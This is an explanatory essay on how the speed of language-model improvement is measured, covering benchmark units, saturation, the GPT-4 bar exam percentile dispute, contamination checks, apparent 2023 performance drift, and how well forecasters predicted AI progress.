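# How fast language models improve, how the pace is measured, and who profits

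## What does it mean to say that language models are improving at a certain speed?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by repeatedly calculating which short piece of text is likely to come next and adding it. Companies have built products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around these models. Since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, better models have appeared every few months, and investors and governments want to know how fast they are improving. Estimates of the yearly improvement include 14 points, a factor of 5 and a factor of 900. These can all be right because they measure different things in different units.

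### How developers build and test a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) in connected layers. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network's prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. In post-training, developers make the model useful by rewarding answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a checker can confirm. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in both stages.

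Developers train a reasoning model, largely through such rewards, to write out long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early example, o1. On a 2024 competition exam for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a scoring program picked from 1,000 attempts. The same model can therefore have several scores on one exam, depending on how much computing power is spent on its answers.

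A benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. A frontier model is one that performs at or near the best measured level when it comes out.

### Inputs, performance and price

People use "the pace of progress" to mean how fast what developers put in grows, how fast the best measured performance improves, or how fast the price of a given level of performance falls.

Inputs are the easiest to measure because computing power, data and money already have units. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown by 5 times a year since 2020, and training costs by 3.5 times a year. A quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year doubles every ln 2 / ln *g* years, so fivefold growth means doubling about every 5.2 months. Some of the growth in compute comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that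 runs have lengthened by 1.4 times a year, but they stop making economic sense beyond about nine months. Growth in inputs can therefore slow for reasons unrelated to how well the models work.

Most people mean improvement in measured performance. Epoch AI's capability score, a single number estimated from many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) found that the odds of a model resolving an issue in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, multiplied by 5.8 each year. This is close to the fivefold growth in compute only by coincidence, since the two are measured in different units.

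Performance depends roughly on the logarithm of inputs such as compute. Over the middle range of a benchmark, each tenfold increase in compute tends to add a similar number of points to the score. Fivefold annual growth in compute would add about 0.7 times that number each year, so exponential growth in inputs can produce linear growth in scores. People who say AI is growing exponentially and people who say it is improving steadily may therefore be describing the same years, the former by inputs and the latter by results.

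Progress can also be measured by how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls. Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares raw declines that range from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Progress* also reports that running the newest frontier models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and wrote more before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the measured rate of improvement is roughly halved when the cost of the test is held fixed, so a buyer with a constant budget sees slower progress on it than one who always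 takes the best model.

### Why the unit decides the answer

Suppose one model raises the score on a test from 50% to 60%, and a later model raises it from 90% to 98%. The first gain is larger in percentage points, but the second is larger when measured by the odds of success, which are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, *p* / (1 − *p*). The odds rise from 1 to 1.5 in the first case and from 9 to 49 in the second.

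| Unit | 50% to 60% | 90% to 98% | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +10 | +8 | 50% to 60% |
| Ratio of scores | × 1.20 | × 1.09 | 50% to 60% |
| Failures | down by a fifth | down by four fifths | 90% to 98% |
| Odds of success | × 1.5 | × 5.4 | 90% to 98% |
| Log-odds (natural logarithm) | +0.41 | +1.69 | 90% to 98% |

Suppose a model's score rises from 50% to 60%, and later from 90% to 98%. Which gain is larger depends on what the user counts. Someone who gives the model a hundred tasks and counts the finished ones gets ten more from the earlier gain and eight more from the later one. For someone who has to find and repair every failure, the earlier gain cuts repairs by a fifth, from 50 to 40, and the later gain cuts them by four-fifths, from 10 to 2.

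Researchers often use log-odds for trend lines, as Gundlach and colleagues do, because a percentage cannot pass 100 and so cannot keep rising in a straight line. In Kaliaperumal's series, the leading SWE-bench Verified scores include 49% in October 2024, 76.8% in November 2025 and 97% in July 2026. From the first interval to the second, the pace in percentage points hardly changed, from about 26 a year to about 30, but the yearly gain in odds went from threefold to thirtyfold. The series mixes companies' own results with independent ones, and small changes in a score near 100% change the odds a lot (a slip from 97% to 96% cuts them from 32 to 24), so the thirtyfold figure deserves little weight, though the percentage-point figure is no more neutral.

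The phrase "twice as capable" has the same problem. A model that moves from 40% to 80% gets twice as many answers right, makes a third as many errors and has six times the odds of success. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a standard classification of scales to this problem. An ordinal scale gives only an order, so it stays equally valid under any transformation that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also gives meaningful distances, but its zero and the size of its unit are arbitrary. 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, and the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Only a ratio scale, which has a true zero, supports "twice". Correct answers and dollars have a true zero, but nobody has shown that capability does.

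### The case against any vertical axis

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no good measure of general capability to put on the vertical axis of a graph. A graph of its speed would need equal steps on that axis to represent equal amounts of improvement, but every existing measure tracks something related to capability rather than capability itself. A test score has to reflect the skill being tested, and that skill has to reflect whatever one cares about. Even if these relationships are loose, scores can be used to rank people, since the person with the higher mark in a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics. But loose relationships are not enough to show how much better, so someone who gets six marks out of ten is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four.

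Suppose three models released a year apart score 1, 2 and 3 on some scale, so that progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, and progress appears to speed up. Taking their square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and progress appears to slow down. The order of the models is the same each time, so evidence about order alone cannot show whether progress is accelerating. It can still show which model is ahead, when a model first passed a given mark, and how many months a rival needed to reach it.

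*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* traces the distortion to the way people assemble tests. The version of FrontierMath it discusses has 300 hard mathematics problems. A jump of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, which could reflect a broad gain in mathematical skill or one newly learned technique that 60 similar problems required. Even the ranking of models may be unclear. If one model solves 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of a harder set, while another solves 60% and 5%, it is unclear which is better at mathematics.

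Combining many benchmarks into one score may even out the quirks of each. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such scores appear consistent with expert judgements of the models. This is decent support for the ranking of models, but weaker support for the size of the gaps between them, which depends on the curve assumed to relate capability to test results. Designers also tend to build new benchmarks that separate the models available at the time, so benchmarks may agree partly because they were designed in a similar way.

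A better reply points to measures that have their own units, such as money or the time a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can finish. Lewis accepts that economic measures are the least bad, but denies that they measure capability. Thermometers offer some hope, because early ones also disagreed and physicists still arrived at a real temperature scale, though they could calibrate against freezing and boiling points and AI has very few such reference points. The argument seems right about capability in general, but it doesn't undermine claims about a specific quantity or give any reason to think that progress is slow.

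### Saturation and the broken trend line

A benchmark can hide differences between models that score near either end of its scale. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known benchmark of the early chatbot years, with 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Guessing scores 25%, and weaker models did little better than that. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 2.7 billion and 13 billion parameters both scored about 26%, while the full model, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. The paper estimated expert-level accuracy at roughly 89.8%, partly by educated guess.

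Scores on the MMLU benchmark rose by 15 points a year between GPT-3's release in May 2020 and March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86.4%. They then rose by 3 points a year until December 2024, when o1 scored 91.8%. It would be naive to conclude that progress collapsed just as reasoning models appeared.

The room for improvement on the test had shrunk. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or unclear wording. If a perfect model lost the marks for all of those, the highest achievable score would be about 93.5%. With a ceiling of 100%, the remaining gap halved about every 17 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 29 months between GPT-4 and o1, a clear slowdown. With a ceiling of 93.5%, it halved every 12 months and then every 10, a slight speed-up. The lower ceiling is only approximate, because a model can match a faulty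 key by luck or by having memorised it. The test conditions also changed. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were given five worked examples per subject, whereas OpenAI favours plain instructions without examples in *simple-evals*, the source of the o1 figure, and warns there that scores are sensitive to prompting. Because of the uncertain ceiling and the change in test conditions, these scores don't show whether progress slowed.

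*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition, saturation, as one in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not near that level, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. It rates 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's estimated error. These ratings depend heavily on how the error is estimated. To stop huge tests from dominating, the estimate uses the square root of the number of questions, so MMLU's 14,079 test questions would count as about 119. With the true number, only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, although their ranking barely changes. Older benchmarks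 and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

The usual remedy is a harder test. Top models passed human level on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within a year. Its successor, SuperGLUE, lasted about as long, and MMLU followed. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the new test are not comparable with those on the old, so they can't be joined into one long trend line. Even the gap between the same two models depends on the test. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, and o1 are 5 points apart on MMLU and 26 points apart on GPQA Diamond.

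### Which date, and which models

The measured rate also depends on which date we use for each model. OpenAI announced o1's first results on 12 September 2024 and published the full model's system card, the safety document for its release, on 5 December (OpenAI, 2024). Counted from GPT-4, o1's gain on MMLU is 3.6 points a year with the earlier date and 3.1 with the later one. Using release dates instead of the dates when training ended doesn't change the rate if the delay between them is constant, but it lowers the rate if the delay grows. For example, if models that finished training over a three-year period were released over three and a half years, the measured rate would be a seventh lower.

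The choice of which models to count matters at least as much. A trend line through record-setting models can never fall, but a line through all releases can, because it includes models built to be cheap. GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, scored 80.1% on MMLU, lower than GPT-4 had scored two years earlier, but this does not mean that developers had become less capable. In the price data of Gundlach and colleagues, counting every model instead of only those with the best score for the money cuts the yearly price decline by almost half. Similarly, Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year describes the frontier since reasoning models appeared, and the figure for models without reasoning training is 6 points a year.

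Some unreleased models are better than the best released ones. In July 2025, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Companies also use some systems internally that outsiders cannot test. Public trend lines therefore show when an ability became available in a released model, which may be months after the developer first had it.

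## What did test results show when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT at first ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, so people that spring could judge the pace of progress by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. The improvement looked very large, though most of the figures came from OpenAI itself.

Outsiders had started testing GPT models before GPT-4 came out. For *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), legal researchers gave a GPT-3.5 model a practice version of the multiple-choice part of the bar exam, which most American lawyers must pass before they can practise. The model answered 50.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. It reached a passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. When it ranked the four options, the right one was among its top two 71% of the time. The researchers concluded that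 a language model would probably pass this part of the exam soon, and GPT-4 passed the whole exam within three months.

### What OpenAI reported

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (Achiam, Adler and colleagues, 2023) compared the two models on exams written for people and on benchmarks written for machines. For the exams, OpenAI used recent past papers or bought practice material. In multiple-choice sections, the prompt included worked answers from a similar exam, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. Staff adjusted this procedure on one set of papers and took the final score from another. In essay sections, the model answered each question once, and contractors experienced in marking such essays graded the answers. Collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a Stanford research centre, ran the bar exam.

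| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gain | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 | +85 | n/a |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% | +16.4 | × 2.7 |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% | +18.9 | × 2.2 |

The gain on HumanEval was larger than the gain on MMLU in percentage points but smaller in odds. In either unit, GPT-4 was well ahead of what other companies had published. For outside language models without special training for the tests, the best scores Achiam and colleagues list are 70.7% on MMLU, about level with GPT-3.5, and 26.2% on HumanEval.

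Their HumanEval comparison also includes a score of 65.8% that researchers had already reached with a GPT-3.5 model by having it write many candidate programs, along with tests for choosing among them. The older model could therefore achieve almost all of GPT-4's gain on this benchmark by using more computing power on each answer, though GPT-4 needed only one attempt.

GPT-4 ranked no higher than GPT-3.5 relative to human candidates on three exams that involve writing: the essay part of the GRE (a test for admission to graduate school) and two Advanced Placement exams in English, which American pupils take for university credit. On the English literature exam, it ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

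### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

In the same month, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published a 155-page paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", about what an early version of GPT-4 could do. Its researchers made up their own problems instead of using standard tests. One problem, described in ETCentric's *Microsoft Study*, asked how to pile up nine eggs, a nail, a bottle, a laptop and a book so that the pile would not topple. Another was to write a Socratic dialogue about the dangers of language models. The paper called the model's performance "strikingly close to human-level", according to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*.

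Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, dismissed the work as public relations presented as a research paper. In a New York Times article reprinted by The San Juan Daily Star, he noted that the paper's introduction calls its approach subjective and informal. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, accepted that GPT-4 was powerful but doubted that it generated text through anything like human reasoning.

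Inventing problems was sensible, since a model cannot have memorised the answer to a puzzle that nobody has posed before. But when the same people choose the examples and judge the answers, they can show that a model sometimes succeeds at a task, not how often. Without a success rate, the result cannot be compared with the next model's. "Sparks" gave readers a good idea of the range of GPT-4's abilities, but it could not help them estimate how fast models were improving.

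### The bar exam percentile

OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of bar exam candidates, and the result became widely known. Two of the researchers behind the test, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, reported a total score of 297, one point below OpenAI's figure. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* notes that 297 is above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

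No one disputes that GPT-4 passed the bar exam, but its percentile is disputed because the body that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that a percentile near 90 matches unofficial conversions from the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 new ones. The median score in the February chart was about 264, compared with 282 in July, so GPT-4 scored about 34 points above the February median but only about 16 above the July median.

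Martínez estimates that GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile of July candidates and about the 62nd percentile of everyone taking the exam for the first time. Among first-time candidates who passed, the paper gives both the 45th and the 48th percentile. Compared with those who passed, GPT-4 scored at about the 15th percentile on the essays and the 69th on multiple choice. The estimates for first-time candidates are approximate because they assume that scores follow a normal distribution.

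The original researchers rejected this conclusion, as VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reported in May 2023. Still, Martínez has the stronger argument about the comparison group, because readers don't take "top 10% of test-takers" to mean a comparison with people retaking the exam. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of smaller models on the same exam, cites the lower figures.

The dispute affects the comparison with lawyers more than the pace of progress. Both models took the same exam, and changing the comparison group doesn't change their scores of 213 and 298. Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200, and calls the advance over GPT-3.5 "clearly an impressive leap". Essays make up half the total, but GPT-4's essay score of 140 is less certain because Martínez found several problems with how the researchers graded it.

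However, percentiles made the improvement look larger than it was. GPT-4 scored about 80 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam but only about 40 points higher on the LSAT, the law school admission test. A percentile is the share of test takers who scored lower, so an extra mark raises it most in the middle of the distribution, where most scores fall. The same score also earns a higher percentile when the other test takers are weaker.

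### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

If a test question appeared in a model's training data, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a critical study of language models in legal practice, argues that one has to assume GPT-4's training data may have included every earlier bar question and its answer. It adds that OpenAI did not document whether anyone checked the bar exam for contamination.

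It is mistaken about the documentation. In an appendix, Achiam and colleagues describe a check that covered both the exams and the benchmarks. They removed spaces and symbols from each question, picked three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the pre-training data for them. If any string turned up, they counted the question as contaminated. They found that none of the bar exam questions were contaminated, compared with about 0.6% of MMLU and 25% of HumanEval. Leaving out the contaminated problems lowered GPT-4's HumanEval score only slightly, from 67.0% to 65.6%.

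For MMLU this is fairly reassuring. Even if GPT-4 had answered every flagged question from memory and would otherwise have gotten them all wrong, its score would drop by only 0.6 points, far less than its 16.4-point lead over GPT-3.5.

But the check finds only close copies. It would miss a question that someone had reworded on a discussion forum, and OpenAI acknowledges in the report that small differences in the text can hide a match. OpenAI did not search the much smaller post-training data. Since it also kept the training data secret, nobody outside the company could repeat the search. However, leakage could explain the gap between the models only if GPT-4's training data contained many more of the answers than GPT-3.5's did. That is possible, as newer models often train on more text, but nobody has shown it for these tests.

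### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In the summer of 2023, many users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared OpenAI's March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 by giving them the same prompts on eight tasks. Some of the changes between snapshots were very large.

| Task (% correct) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
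|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers in an interval | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Code that runs exactly as the model wrote it | 52 | 10 | 22 | 2 |
| The same code without the surrounding text | 52 | 70 | 46 | 48 |

(A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of its squared digits, over and over, eventually gives 1.)

Scores on other tasks changed less, or in the opposite direction. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%. Its score on questions requiring several Wikipedia searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, largely because the March version had often failed to use the answer format that the surrounding software needed.

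In July 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied to the study in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguish a model's capability, which it acquires in pre-training, from its behaviour, which a company can change cheaply and often in post-training. A model may keep an ability but stop showing it in response to a particular prompt. They thought the study had found changes in behaviour but no evidence of lost capability.

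The code results support them. The June version of GPT-4 had started wrapping its programs in formatting marks, which made them fail in an automatic checker. The first version of the study did not test whether the code was otherwise correct. When Chen and colleagues added that test in a revision, they found that GPT-4 had improved from 52% to 70%.

In the first version of the study, all 500 numbers in the prime number test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", and they judged all the models equally bad at the task. Chen and colleagues then repeated their test with 500 primes and 500 composites. The March version scored 84%, compared with the 50% it would have scored by calling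 every number prime.

The choice of composites can explain why the two results seem to conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about 67% of composites end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the balanced test. The match with GPT-4's score does not prove that it used this shortcut, but Chen and colleagues report that the March version handled multiples of 2 and 5 correctly, and they show it failing to notice that 4,323 is divisible by 3.

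In March, GPT-4 followed the instruction to reason step by step, and its answers averaged 638 characters. By June, it usually replied with just "No", and the average had fallen to 4. When the researchers left out the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the fall in accuracy was linked to the missing steps. A different prompt might have restored the steps, so this was a change in behaviour in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. They concede that this is little comfort to a user whose prompt has stopped working.

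The coding problems are also a check on contamination, because their earliest public solutions dated from December 2022, after GPT-4 had finished its main training. After the researchers removed the extra text, GPT-4 scored 52% to GPT-3.5's 46% in March, and 70% to 48% in June. The March lead was only three problems out of 50. The June lead of eleven is better evidence that GPT-4 was stronger on code it could not have memorised, though the website rated all the problems as easy.

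James Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse overall. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name. Between the tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. A score therefore applies to a particular version on a particular date, which the product's name alone does not identify.

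### Fifteen points a year, or fifty-six?

The MMLU scores give several yearly rates, depending on the interval. The table starts from the 43.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for GPT-3.

| Interval | Gain in points | Time | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4, by release | 42.5 | 2.8 years | 15 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 (as ChatGPT), by release | 26.1 | 2.5 years | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 (as ChatGPT) to GPT-4, by release | 16.4 | 3.5 months | 56 |
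| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, by end of training | 16.4 | about 6 months | about 33 |

All four rates come from the same three scores. The first rate is a time-weighted average of the second and third, so it hides the difference between them. Companies release major models only occasionally, so the best published score stays flat for long stretches and then jumps. An interval that begins shortly before a jump and ends with it gives a high rate. In the spring of 2023, people had this kind of interval in mind because ChatGPT had just made the subject famous.

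The release dates are also a poor guide to when the progress happened. OpenAI says the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022. GPT-4 finished in August 2022, according to the safety document attached to its technical report, and OpenAI spent the following months testing and adjusting it. The better model therefore existed three months before ChatGPT's release.

The technical report suggests that the extra months of adjustment did not produce much of the gain. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% afterwards. Dating both models by the end of training lowers the rate to about 33 points a year, though it could be anywhere from about 28 to 49 because "early 2022" is vague.

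Short intervals can also produce implausible annual rates. *ChatLog* (2023), a second record of ChatGPT's results, tracked the product month by month and found that its score on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, fell from 58.07% in March 2023 to 48.20% in April. That is a decline of 118 points a year, which would have brought the score to zero before the autumn. This projection isn't credible, but the figure of 56 was calculated in the same way, over an interval only a few months longer.

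A forecaster extending the MMLU line in March 2023 would have predicted a score of 100% by mid-June 2023 using the release-based rate of 56 points a year, or by early 2024 using the release-based rate of 15. Both predictions would have been wrong, since even o1 scored below 100% in December 2024.

By the end of 2023, observers had good reason to believe that GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5. The advantage appeared across many kinds of test, it was too large for the known leaks to explain, and Martínez had reproduced one important part of it. Other evidence had begun to arrive, such as user votes on the website Chatbot Arena and a leaked Google memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. But the best-known series of scores still covered only three models, all from one company. Scores rose by 10 points a year between the first and second models and by 56 points a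 year between the second and third, so there was no steady pace to extrapolate.

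## What did forecasters expect in the early chatbot years, and what happened?

Before ChatGPT came out, several groups recorded forecasts of how fast AI would improve. These forecasts included dates and numbers, so they can be compared with later results without relying on hindsight. Most of the forecasts for tests with definite right answers were too low.

### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU scores

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters gave probability distributions, so he could check both their central guesses and the ranges they thought plausible. Two of the benchmarks, MMLU and MATH, tested language models. MATH is a set of problems from school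 mathematics contests.

| Benchmark and date | Central forecast | Made in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | August 2021 | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | August 2021 | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | 21% | August 2021 | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | July 2022 | 86.4% |

The best MATH score in August 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model passed 50% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due. A deadline one day earlier would have made the MATH forecast look much better. It would not have changed the MMLU result, which was also outside the forecasters' 90% range, because DeepMind's Chinchilla model had reached that score in March. The other two benchmarks tested image and video systems. Scores were about 2 points above the forecast for video recognition and about 4 points below it for resistance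 to deliberately altered images.

Steinhardt published his own forecasts for 2023 in July 2022, just after Minerva. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him much. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer and did well on MATH, but again missed badly on MMLU.

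GPT-4, which set the 2023 MMLU record, finished its main training in August 2022, the month Hypermind's forecasts closed, so the MMLU question was partly about a model that already existed. One forecaster did not answer the question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

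| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An event with a 9% probability happens fairly often, so one row alone isn't proof of a bad forecast. The four outcomes were not independent, because the same general improvement in models raised all four scores. If they had been, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. If instead the easier outcomes always came with the hardest, the chance of all four would equal that of the Olympiad result alone, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Even on that assumption, both groups expected too little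 progress, and the superforecasters were further off.

The superforecasters erred partly because they missed recent news. According to Steinhardt, in the opening round they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, because they had not accounted for Minerva, which had just scored 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

The participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and the typical individual was no more accurate than a rule that extends the current trend. The experts did better on AI, so a good general forecasting record was little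 help in predicting it.

### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly asked researchers when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For its 2022 survey, it contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 738 responded. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2059, a date the group later recalculated as 2060.

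In the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, the group surveyed 2,778 researchers from six venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put the new 50% date at 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year. The larger pool of conferences does not seem to explain the shift, since it had little effect on the answers.

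The dates themselves are unreliable because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, when Grace and colleagues gave researchers a probability and asked how many years it would take for machines to do every task better and more cheaply, the 50% point was 17 years away. When they gave a number of years and asked for the probability, it was 34 years away. They asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which should mean nearly the same as every task, and the answer was 2116, down from 2164 the year before. Wording can thus move the date by more than a year of dramatic news did. The change between surveys is better evidence than either survey's date, because both surveys mixed the two ways of asking in the same proportions. Even the 34-year answer from 2023 is shorter than the 37 years that researchers gave in 2022.

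Researchers' forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved earlier by 1.0 year on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. So ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' views of the distant future more than their views of what AI would do next.

Most of these forecasts can't be checked yet, but one of the longest can. In 2023 the researchers expected that it would take 27 years for an AI to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house ten years earlier than that. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved another,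 the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The survey question required an AI to work without further human input, and Alpöge steered the early part of the proof, so it may not meet the strict wording. Even so, the forecast was probably off by more than two decades.

### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

Developers had a better method than asking people, at least for one quantity. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and it falls smoothly as training compute grows. Achiam and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained small models in the same way as GPT-4 and fitted their losses to the formula

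*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is training compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, while *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes. If *b* were −0.05, for example, 10,000 times more compute would cut the first term to 63% of its size. None of the small models used more than about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at partial results, and the final loss matched it closely.

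Buyers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would write a correct program on HumanEval. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because a success rate of zero has no logarithm to extrapolate.

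Extrapolation failed altogether on other tasks. One, called Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline. Instead, GPT-4 did very well.

Even a perfect formula of this kind relates performance to compute, not time, so a forecaster predicting next year's best score must also guess how much companies will spend and what new methods they will find. Minerva's jump on MATH came largely from extra training on mathematical text and from having the model write out its steps. A curve fitted to earlier models could not have accounted for these changes.

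### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. MMLU was one of their examples, because only the largest version of GPT-3 did much better than guessing. If many abilities emerge this way, forecasters can learn little from a smooth loss curve about what the next model will be able to do.

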